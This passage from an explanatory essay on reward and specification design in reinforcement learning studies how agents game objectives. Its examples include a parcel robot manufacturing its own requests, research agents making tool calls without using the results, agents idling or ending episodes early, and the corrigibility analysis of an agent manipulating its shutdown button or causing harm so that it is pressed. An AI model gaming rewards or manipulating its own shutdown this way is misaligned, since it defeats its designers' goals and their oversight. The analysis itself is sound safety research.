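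*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) discusses a similar arbiter that may grant access only while an outside signal permits it. The designer can assume that the signal comes on infinitely often, or relax the obligation so that the arbiter may wait while the signal is off. Both repairs are sound only if the system can't control the signal, because an agent that could switch it off could escape its obligation under either one. A synthesis program reports that the original specification is impossible to satisfy, whereas a learning algorithm still returns a policy, whose low score could also mean too little training.

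Combining safety and progress into one pass-or-fail condition also changes how the agent treats danger. Suppose the warehouse robot has limited time. On a slow route to the shelf, it reaches it with probability 0.6 and otherwise runs out of time without harm. On a fast route, it reaches it with probability 0.7 and otherwise collides.

| Policy | Collision risk | Score for G ¬collision | Score with F shelf added | Weighted score |
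|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow route | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Fast route | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.05 |

When F shelf is added to the safety requirement, the robot takes the fast route, which is the most dangerous of the three policies. The formula is false whether the robot arrives late or crashes, so the robot accepts a 30 percent risk of collision in exchange for a 10-point gain in arrivals.

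The weighted score comes from a measure that Berducci and colleagues use to evaluate policies, but not to train them. It gives 1 point for safety and half a point for reaching the target (the table omits its smaller term for comfort). The slow route scores highest. But if the only route ended in either success or a collision, setting out would beat standing still only if the probability of success were above two thirds. Below that, standing still is optimal again, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

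*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats the safety requirements as constraints and uses only the target and comfort requirements to shape the reward. With a 5 percent cap on collisions, the warehouse robot could take the fast route in one sixth of its episodes and the slow route in the rest, reaching the shelf with probability 0.617. If the fast route were the only one, the robot would have to stand still in five out of six episodes to stay within the cap.

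## What does an agent do when the triggering event is required to occur?

If an agent avoids a trigger, the designer can require the trigger to happen. This is a patch, a change to the objective that excludes one known unwanted way of meeting it. The new formula is

F trigger ∧ G(trigger → F response),

which for the parcel robot becomes F request ∧ G(request → F delivered). As noted earlier, a shut counter then scores 0 and an open one 0.72, so opening beats idling. Agents can learn to meet such a clause, as those of Bacchiani did on the frozen lake when they had to visit the "act" square.

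Visiting a square is the agent's own job. A request should come from a customer, but F request is true whoever makes the request.

### How the robot makes its own request

Suppose each addressee has a request button beside the front door, within the robot's reach. In one episode, the robot has time either to run the counter or to make one trip to a door. If it makes the trip, it can press the button itself and then hand over the parcel, which always works. The trace contains a request followed by a delivery, so the robot scores 1.

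The robot's press is a manufactured trigger, a triggering event that the agent brings about itself to earn credit for the event or for the response. Even if the robot delivered no more reliably at the door than at the counter, it would score 0.9, because it would no longer depend on a customer turning up. The other 0.1 of its score comes from picking a request that is easy to fulfil. The robot would prefer the trip whenever its probability of success is above 0.72, even if the robot were less reliable at the door than at the counter. The counter stays shut, as it did before the patch.

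The usual audits miss this behaviour. A do-nothing script scores 0, so the objective passes that check. Under the original rule, the robot at the door has a vacuity score of 0 for "delivered", because each of its traces contains a request that needed a delivery. The robot that always opens has a worse score of 0.22. Under the patched formula, the score cannot distinguish between policies. Replacing "delivered" with "false" gives F request ∧ G ¬request, which no trace satisfies, so every successful trace counts as non-vacuous. Bacchiani treats parts of a formula that are indispensable in this way as sanity checks, not as ordinary evidence.

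Some triggers are events the designer would rather never see. In Bacchiani's Taxi task, the taxi sets off the maintenance warning by entering a certain situation, so a clause requiring the warning to occur would train the taxi to trigger it. In his grid world with a moving enemy, a similar clause would train the agent to approach the enemy in order to move away afterward.

### Making work in order to do it

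*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and may create messes so that it can clean them. In a variant from *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), a robotic vacuum cleaner punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. Both are thought experiments. One remedy in the 2016 agenda is to cap the total reward, which would limit how many messes are worth making. A cap would not help with the parcel robot, because its reward is already capped at 1 per episode and it can earn that by manufacturing a single request.

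*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives another hypothetical case, in which a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. Something close to this happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each stretch away from the goal created another chance to ride towards it.

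In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1 and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair indefinitely. Potential-based shaping fixes this by subtracting 3 for the step back, so the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps without a bonus.

This works for the bicycle because the underlying reward already favours reaching the goal, but the parcel robot's original objective favours a shut counter. If the bonus for requests followed this scheme, the robot would gain nothing by pressing buttons, but the counter would stay shut.

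### Research agents that call tools without using the results

A deep research agent is a language model that answers questions by repeatedly searching and reading external sources. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a failure in such agents that they call tool-call hacking. Designers commonly train these agents with the reward

R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer,

which combines a score for well-formed output, including tool calls, with a score for the final answer. Neither part depends on whether the agent used what the tool returned. An agent engages in tool-call hacking if it earns a high reward while its reasoning does not depend on the tool's results. The match with F trigger is loose, since this reward does not demand a call outright, but the agent can still earn credit for a call without doing the work that the call should support.

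Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. Web searches made up 94.6 percent of the new agent's calls, and the browser, which opens the pages a search finds, made up 3.2 percent. This imbalance suggests poor use of tools, but it does not show that the agent ignored its search results. A more direct test replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as though it had found the information. Ma and colleagues say this happened consistently, but they give one example and no rate.

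Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped. Training then averages three rewards:

- The citation reward is +1 for each step whose declaration and citations are valid and consistent and −1 for each other step, averaged over the steps.
- The sensitivity reward depends on an intervention. If the agent called a result helpful, the trainer swaps cited passages for off-topic text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. If the agent called it unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far that probability rises.
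- The answer reward at first depends mostly on whether the cited passages support the answer, and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

If the first reward were the only one, an agent could easily collect +1 every time by calling a tool, declaring the result unhelpful and citing nothing. This agent would earn nothing from the sensitivity test if its verdict never changed, and it would have no cited passages to support its answer.

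Proof-of-Use outscored the retrained DeepResearcher by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points on each of seven datasets, which together contained 3,197 questions. A language model judged the answers. On the two datasets used for training, Proof-of-Use scored 67.2 and 78.0, compared with 61.7 and 67.4 for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding a useless tool also lowered its score less. On a set of biomedical questions, the original DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while Proof-of-Use fell from 45.6 to 43.9.

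Part of the Proof-of-Use agent's advantage may come from its initial training on example runs written by GPT-5, since Ma and colleagues trained their baseline from scratch. An agent trained only on those examples scored 45.5 on the first dataset, well below the baseline, so the examples alone do not explain the advantage. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the new rewards from the effect of combining them with this initial training.

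### The shutdown button

The parcel robot avoids requests under the original rule and makes them under the patched one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the same two incentives in a hypothetical AI system with a shutdown button. In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives the utility of its normal task. If they do, it receives a separate utility, which has its highest value, c, when the agent shuts down.

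Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal utility to either lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

| Value of shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

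The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lowered its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such manipulative action, a low enough c makes it worthwhile to prevent the press and a high enough c makes it worthwhile to cause it. They add that an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

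The parcel robot has a similar balance point. Let v be the score for an episode without a request, which is 1 under the original rule and 0 under the patch. Keeping the counter shut earns v and opening it earns 0.2v + 0.72, so the two are equal at v = 0.9. But opening the counter is never the best choice at any value of v. If v is below 1, the trip to the door is better than both because it earns 1. If v is 1 or more, keeping the counter shut earns more than opening it.

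### Utility indifference

A more flexible way to balance the two cases is utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists its aims: the agent should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent a press, and should not want to cause one. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives an adjustment f whenever somebody presses the button. For a first action a, the adjustment is

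f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where U_N is the normal utility and U_S is the shutdown utility. This makes the two cases equally valuable on average, so the total expected utility of a is simply E[U_N | no press; a]. The agent will not pay any cost, however small, merely to change the probability of a press.

But the agent will not put any effort into keeping the shutdown button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes any effort, the agent skips it, because f compensates for any loss of shutdown utility.

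The other defect comes from conditioning the expectation on "no press". Suppose a coin is about to land, and normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "no press" implies heads, and its expected utility rises to 10. The chance of heads hasn't changed, but the agent has removed tails from the average. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

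Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, takes the opposite approach and gives the agent the goal of shutting down. An agent with access to its own off-button would then press it, and Goldstein argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing it is not so serious. It is acceptable for this agent to cause the trigger itself because shutting down is the safe outcome, whereas nobody benefits when the parcel robot presses the button at a door.

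Indifference to requests would not suit the parcel counter either. The owner wants the robot to make itself available to customers without inventing requests, and a fully indifferent robot would have no reason to open the counter. Indifference suits a shutdown button because its designer wants the agent not to care whether anyone presses it.

### Requests that arrive whatever the robot does

The remaining remedies try to separate a customer's request from the robot's own. The table compares them with the two rules above.

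| Objective | Counter shut | Counter open | Trip to a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| A request must occur | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| A customer's request must occur | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Original rule, requests independent of the robot | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Score only episodes with a request | Undefined | 0.9 | 1 |

In training, a simulator can generate requests with probability 0.8 whether the counter is open or shut. The designer keeps the original rule and drops F request, the requirement that a request eventually occur. A robot that shuts the counter leaves every request unanswered and scores 0.2, the share of episodes without a request. If it keeps the counter open, it scores 0.92, the most it can achieve. If the designer also kept F request, days without customers would count as failures. The robot would then score only 0.72 with the counter open, and would again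 gain by pressing buttons itself on those days.

Independent requests also prevent the robot from choosing its customers. In the earlier example of light and heavy parcels, from the discussion of the witness floor, the robot delivers a heavy parcel with probability 0.7. Opening for heavy parcels scores 0.76 and staying shut scores 0.2, so the robot opens for both kinds.

These figures assume that a delivery counts only for the customer who asked. If the simulator has only one label, "delivered", the robot could ignore a customer at the counter, go to a door and press the button there. Its delivery at the door would also satisfy the request of the customer at the counter, if it came later in the episode.

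Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger when a policy has avoided it, but he does not test how this affects training. His closest evidence comes from the Absent Supervisor task, where the environment determines whether a supervisor is present. The formula requires the agent to avoid a punished action when the supervisor is absent. With the sparse acceptance reward, the agents in all 50 seeds satisfied the formula only half the time. With distance shaping, all 50 satisfied it every time. An agent may therefore fail to learn the response even when it cannot control the trigger.

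Some triggers necessarily depend on the agent's actions. For the taxi's maintenance warning, the designer would have to start some episodes with the warning already on. Also, a robot trained in a simulator that always keeps the counter open never learns whether to open it. If the robot goes on learning at a real counter that it can shut, the original rule will again reward it for shutting the counter.

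### Recording who caused the trigger

The designer can instead split the label "request" into "customer request" and "robot request", and require a customer request. The trip to the door then scores 0, and opening the counter scores highest, at 0.72. But a button can't detect who pressed it, so the designer needs another sensor, such as a reader for customers' cards.

Even with a perfect record of who pressed the button, the robot could cause a request indirectly by ringing the doorbell and persuading the addressee to make one. If this always worked and the robot then delivered with probability 0.9, it would score 0.9, more than it gets by waiting at the counter. Whether this is acceptable persuasion or a manufactured trigger depends on what the addressee wanted. Soares and colleagues make the related objection that an agent penalized for manipulation still has a reason to look for methods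 that fall outside the designer's definition.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests leaving a few plausible loopholes open as trip wires and stopping the agent if it uses one. For example, the designer could leave the door button working and set an alarm to go off when the robot presses it. The alarm would reveal the robot's incentive to press the button without removing that incentive, and a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and use a less obvious method.

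### Testing for influence and discounting it

A designer can use a causal model of the task to check whether an objective gives the agent a reason to influence the trigger. The designer takes the score of one action, replaces the trigger's value with the value it would have had under another action, holds everything else fixed and recomputes the score. If the score changes, the agent gains or loses through its effect on the trigger. Researchers who study causal models of agents call this an instrumental control incentive.

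Under the patched rule, the trip to the door scores 1. The score drops to 0 if the button is treated as unpressed, which it would have been had the robot stayed in, so the test detects the incentive to press it. Under the original rule, the shut counter scores 1, but only 0.2 once the designer adds the requests that an open counter would have attracted, so the test also detects the incentive to avoid requests. When requests arrive independently of the agent's actions, the replacement doesn't change the score.

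Unfortunately, the test also flags agents that serve real customers. Under the patched rule, an open counter scores 0.72, and removing the requests it attracts lowers this to 0. The test can't be used to distinguish between attracting customers and impersonating them, so the designer still has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

A path-specific objective builds that decision into the score by leaving out the agent's influence along chosen causal paths. For the parcel robot, the designer could calculate every score as if requests had arrived at the rate expected when the counter is open and nobody tampers with the buttons. Opening would then score 0.92 and the other two options 0.2, as with independent requests. The simulator would not have to issue the requests itself, but the designer would need a reliable model of what customers would have done.

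The choice of baseline matters because if the designer used a shut counter, no requests would enter the calculation and every action would score 1. Even with the right baseline, the robot would have no reason to repair a broken request button, because the calculation would include requests whether or not the button worked. This resembles the construction agent's indifference to its machines' shutdown controls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses the general idea as "variable indifference" and warns that the designer may pick an imperfect stand-in for the variable that matters, such as the button's signal in place of the customer's wish.

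### Scoring only the episodes with a request

The designer could also stop requiring the trigger and measure how well the robot responds when it occurs:

P(every request leads to a delivery | at least one request).

If the robot opens in a fraction q of episodes, this score is 0.72q / 0.8q = 0.9 for any q above zero. At q = 0 the score is 0/0, which is undefined, so the designer has to assign a value. Assigning 1 makes keeping the counter shut optimal again. A value of 0 rules that out, but a robot that opens one day a year still scores as well as one that opens every day.

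Like the fulfilment ratio from process mining, the conditional score favours easy requests. If light and heavy parcels are equally common, the robot scores 0.845 by serving both and 0.99 by opening only for light ones. With the button at the door, it scores 1. A robot that could cancel a request after dropping the parcel would also score 1, because only successful requests would remain in the average. The mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails is an equivalent case.

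The citation reward in Proof-of-Use is an average of this kind, and Ma and colleagues set it to 0 for an agent that answers without calling a tool. If each citation is valid with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1. On this reward alone, an agent that gets fewer than half its citations right does better by never calling a tool, and a single valid citation earns as much as nine valid ones. The other two rewards also affect whether avoiding tools is the better choice, since an agent that calls no tools gets nothing for supporting its answer with evidence.

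To encourage more service, the designer can replace the ratio with a fixed penalty. In each episode with at least one request, the robot loses c, and it earns 1 if every request leads to a delivery. If it delivers with probability d, opening earns 0.8(d − c) on average, so it gains by opening whenever d exceeds c. With c = 0.6, opening earns 0.312 when parcels are light and 0.08 when they are heavy, so the robot opens in both cases. But a trip to the door earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is more than either, so the designer still has to keep the robot's own requests from counting.

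## Do penalties for inactivity and elapsed time work?

A designer can also discourage idleness without changing the formula. A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward at every time step, whatever the agent does. An inactivity penalty subtracts reward only on steps when the agent does nothing or stays where it is. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, without subtracting a penalty.

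A step penalty changes the agent's choice only if its options take different amounts of time. If the parcel robot's episode always lasts 20 steps, a penalty of c per step subtracts 20c from the score whether the counter is open or shut, so the robot still keeps it shut. Suppose instead that the episode ends as soon as the robot makes a requested delivery, at step 5. Keeping the counter shut then scores 1 − 20c and opening it scores 0.92 − 9.2c, so opening is better once c exceeds about 0.007.

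### The penalty window

Once an episode can end early, the agent may look for the quickest way to end it. Consider a robot with three options and no discounting:

- It can attempt its task. After 6 steps it reaches the goal (+1) with probability 0.4 or falls into a pit (−1) with probability 0.6.
- It can idle until the episode ends after 20 steps.
- It can walk into a nearby pit (−1), which takes 1 step.

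With a step penalty of c, these options are worth −0.2 − 6c, −20c and −1 − c.

| Step penalty | Attempt | Idle | Nearby pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | **0** | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | −0.26 | **−0.20** | −1.01 |
| 0.05 | **−0.50** | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| 0.2 | −1.40 | −4.00 | **−1.20** |

The attempt is better than idling if the penalty c is above 0.2/14, or about 0.014, and better than jumping into the nearby pit if c is below 0.8/5, or 0.16. The robot idles if c is below this range and jumps into the pit to end the penalties if c is above it.

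The range of step penalties that make the attempt the best option depends on the robot's skill. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the range runs from (1 − 2p)/14 to 2p/5. At p = 0.2 it narrows to 0.043–0.08, and below about p = 0.13 no penalty works. A robot at the start of training may well succeed that rarely. With a penalty of 0.1, the attempt is the best option for a robot that succeeds 40 percent of the time, but the nearby pit is the best option for one that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

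A longer time limit increases the total penalty for idling. With 200 idle steps instead of 20, the lower end of the window drops to about 0.001, while the upper end stays at 0.16.

The designer can remove the upper limit on c by penalizing a robot that falls into a pit for the steps it did not use, so that every failure carries a time penalty of 20c. The attempt is then worth −0.2 − 14.4c, which is always better than the nearby pit at −1 − 20c and is better than idling at −20c once c exceeds about 0.036. This rule has the same effect as a larger goal reward, because adding 20c to every outcome leaves idling at 0 and the pit at −1 but raises the reward for success from 1 to 1 + 14c. A designer who worries only about idling could get the same result by raising the goal reward above 1.5.

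Discounting mainly discourages delay and does not help this robot. It moves the attempt's value of −0.2 closer to 0 but never above it, so idling remains the best choice.

### Why shaping cannot remove an idle optimum

Potential-based shaping can reward a robot for each step towards the goal instead of penalising it for inactivity. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) notes that this leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks, a result it credits to Ng and colleagues (1999). So if standing still was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards.

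In standard undiscounted potential-based shaping, the potential is 0 after the episode ends, so the shaping rewards add up to minus the starting potential, whatever happens during the episode. If the pit robot starts at a potential of −0.5, every option gains 0.5. The attempt is then worth 0.3, idling 0.5 and the nearby pit −0.5, so the robot still idles. A step penalty can change the ranking of the options because its total depends on the length of the episode.

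If the designer sets the final potential to 0 at the goal and in the pits but forgets episodes that run out of time, shaping can seem to cure idling, but only because the designer has accidentally added a bonus of 0.5 to every ending except a time-out. An idle robot finishes at the potential it started with and gains nothing, while the attempt gains 0.5, which brings its total to 0.3, compared with 0 for idling. If the bonus were larger than 1, even walking into the nearby pit would score higher than idling.

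### Where step penalties work

Early research on step penalties studied how quickly an agent could find a goal. It distinguished a goal-reward representation, which rewards the agent only for reaching the goal, from an action-penalty representation, which penalizes every action. Earlier work had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to reach a goal, even in a deterministic world. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing every action makes the problem tractable, as does suitably changing the learner's initial estimates.

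A penalty for each action can help a Q-learning agent explore. Suppose all of the agent's estimates start at 0. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, every action looks equally good until the agent happens to reach the goal. If every action carries a penalty of 1, the estimate for an action falls once the agent has tried it, which steers the agent towards untried actions. Koenig and Simmons also showed how the number of steps needed to reach the goal depends on the layout of the states.

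Some worlds contain traps, such as a staircase that an indoor robot can fall down. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, showed that with undiscounted action penalties, if any plan is certain to reach the goal, the plan with the highest expected reward is too. A trapped robot accumulates penalties forever, so any chance of getting trapped outweighs the steps a shortcut would save.

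Discounting removes this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, being trapped forever adds up to a total penalty of only 100. The total for a safe 50-step route is about 39.5, while a 10-step route with a 10 percent chance of a trap averages about 18.6, so the robot takes the dangerous route. The pit in the earlier example is even more attractive, because falling into it stops the penalties.

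More recent experiments show that a constant step penalty can train a robot well if the robot has no way to quit. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They compared a reward of −1 per step, which lasted until the arm reached the target and nearly stopped, with a contact reward and a guiding reward. The contact reward gave 1 for each step on the target, and the guiding reward also penalized distance from the target. They trained 30 agents with each reward on each version of the task.

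| Average steps to reach the target | Step penalty | Contact reward | Guiding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large target | 18.5 | 49.6 | 56.9 |
| Small target | 43.0 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

The agents with the step penalty learned more slowly but ended up faster, and they also stayed on the target longer.

In this design, the episode continues when time runs out. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the agent is penalized for the time the reset takes. In one example, an agent times out three times at 100 steps, is penalized 20 for each reset, and then succeeds in 25 steps, for a return of −385. Only reaching the target ends the penalties, so these tasks have no equivalent of the nearby pit.

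The agent also has to reach the goal by chance often enough to learn from it. In a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, an untrained policy succeeded about 47 times in 20,000 steps with a 10-step time limit, but less than once on average with a 5,000-step limit. Vasan and colleagues suggest aiming for at least ten such successes. They used this rule to set time limits for four physical robots, all of which learned to reach their targets from camera images after 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience.

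### Quitting to stop the charges

Step penalties can also arise by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied two common ways of turning the discriminator's output into a reward. One reward is always negative, so it acts as a step penalty, while the other is always positive. With both, the agent implicitly receives 0 once the episode ends.

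An always-positive reward encourages the agent to keep the episode going, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, earning 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second. Going back from the second state to the first earns about 0, but it lets the agent collect the 0.3 again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 0.77 and a route with one detour earns about 1.06.

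The bias from always-positive rewards helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying up. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always answered 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's performance. But when a robot arm had to finish its task quickly, an agent with always-positive rewards failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations.

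An always-negative reward acts as a step penalty, which the agent can escape by ending the episode. A third type of reward, which can be positive or negative, has the same problem early in training. The classifier can then easily distinguish the untrained agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

The remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If the agent stops where the expert would have continued, that state can carry a penalty. This serves the same purpose as penalizing the pit robot for its unused steps, but the designer does not have to set the penalty by hand.

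### How much risk a penalty buys

Penalizing idleness also makes the agent more willing to take risks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure this. A designer compares staying parked with a trip that either succeeds or ends in a crash, and calculates the probability of success at which both options have the same expected return.

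For the pit robot, this probability is (1 − 14c)/2. Without a step penalty, the robot sets out only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of reaching the goal. With a penalty of 0.05, well inside the window, it sets out if the chance is at least 15 percent. The penalty that stops the robot from idling also makes it set out when a fall is more likely, so the designer has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

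Knox and colleagues could apply their checks to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven gave a higher total reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still favored driving over staying parked when crashes were frequent. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the stricter one would do so for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. These reward functions combine several terms, so the results don't show how much of the problem comes from penalizing elapsed time.

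Raising the penalty for a crash makes the car sit idle again. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that drives badly may correctly learn not to set out, and then never improve. They suggest starting with either a policy that already drives reasonably well or a small crash penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows that agents' behavior can change abruptly as a penalty increases. It uses SafeLife, a grid world where agents create or remove patterns of living cells while trying not to disturb others. The penalty is for side effects, not time. In the removal task, small penalties made little difference. Above a coefficient of about 0.35, the agents gave up the task and their side effects soon fell to nearly zero. No intermediate value produced an agent that was both safe and useful, because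 safety improved only after performance had dropped.

In the creation task, every trained agent scored below one that does nothing. Adding an inactivity penalty there would push the agents back towards behaviour that scored lower on the benchmark than idling.

### When the agent moves for the sake of moving

An inactivity penalty gives the robot no reason to choose the nearby pit, because it applies only to idle steps and not to all elapsed time. If the pit robot loses c for each idle step, the attempt is worth −0.2, idling is worth −20c and the nearby pit is worth −1. The attempt is the best of the three for any c above 0.01, however large.

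But the robot may also be able to pace back and forth for 20 steps. Pacing avoids the penalty and is worth 0, so it beats the attempt at every value of c. The penalty then makes the robot move without making it do any more work. Penalizing "no movement over the last ten steps" has the same flaw, since the robot can walk in a larger circle.

Rewards for activity create an incentive similar to that of penalties for inactivity, and they have produced the best-known cases of pointless movement. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts one from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

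Language-model agents can learn to make unnecessary tool calls when the reward does not penalize them. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), an agent was trained to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward gave credit for each necessary call and had no penalty for extra ones. After 100 training steps, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with the 3.15 needed. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97 percent of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer. Rewards that also included precision, the share of calls that were necessary, brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

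*LexiHorizon* (2026), a training method for search agents, gives a bonus for tool calls only when the agent's answer earns a reward. Each call increases that reward by 0.5 percent, up to 15 percent, so the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. An agent with a correct answer can still get a slightly higher reward by making unnecessary calls.

Another option is to penalize repetition instead of stillness. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained on the same text games, one of which received a penalty for repeated observations. The penalized agent revisited fewer locations, won more games and needed fewer actions. The comparison used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and one training run per setting, so the evidence is preliminary. This kind of penalty would apply to the pacing robot, but also to a robot that has to wait at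 its counter for a customer.

### Length and turn penalties for language models

Developers of language models usually penalize elapsed time to discourage unnecessary work. A reasoning model may write pages before answering a simple question, and a search agent may keep searching after it has found what it needs. A penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) or each search reduces the excess, but it can also teach the model to give up early.

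In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for each token it wrote. After 50 training steps, its average answer to school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. Its average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. On a harder set of problems, the same calculation gives −0.33 before training and −0.12 after, both lower than the 0 a model would have received for writing nothing.

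Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, first trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers alone. It soon searched on almost every question, and about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty for searching, the agent searched far less, but its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalized agent, and training collapsed around step 250. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the agent avoiding searches it needed.

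Timing may be part of the problem. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Li and Shi describe how this can happen under a common training method, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt at a hard task fails, all of them earn the same outcome reward and only the penalty separates their scores, so the attempt that did the least scores highest and is reinforced.

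In Li and Shi's experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone never succeeded on any random seed. Li and Shi therefore advise designers to penalize specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. They tested this advice on command-line tasks by rewarding success and penalizing destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Success rates were about 10 percent with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference within the variation between seeds. One of the researchers works for a company that builds such agents, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper, so independent replication would be valuable.

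Tang and colleagues introduce a search penalty only after accuracy stops improving, and apply it only to fully correct answers. To set the penalty's size, they have the agent try each question with and without search. If the agent can usually answer without searching, the penalty counts every search. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty counts only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. On seven question-answering benchmarks, their larger model averaged 48.7 percent accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, while the most accurate competing method reached 49.8 percent with 2.19.

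Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the direct reward for giving up. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, so a long attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than giving up quickly, as long as the penalty stays below 1. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that also switches the penalty off when accuracy drops. But *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not match the question's difficulty.

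This remedy would not help the pit robot. If the step penalty applied only to successful attempts, idling would again have a value of 0, which is higher than the attempt's −0.2 − 2.4c. The remedy suits question answering because a wrong answer there scores no lower than silence.

Scoring some failures lower than others can also encourage a model to give up. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit, because about 10 percent of the model's outputs had run on repetitively. On a question where the model is more likely to exceed the limit than to succeed, a quick wrong answer scores better on average than an attempt to solve it.

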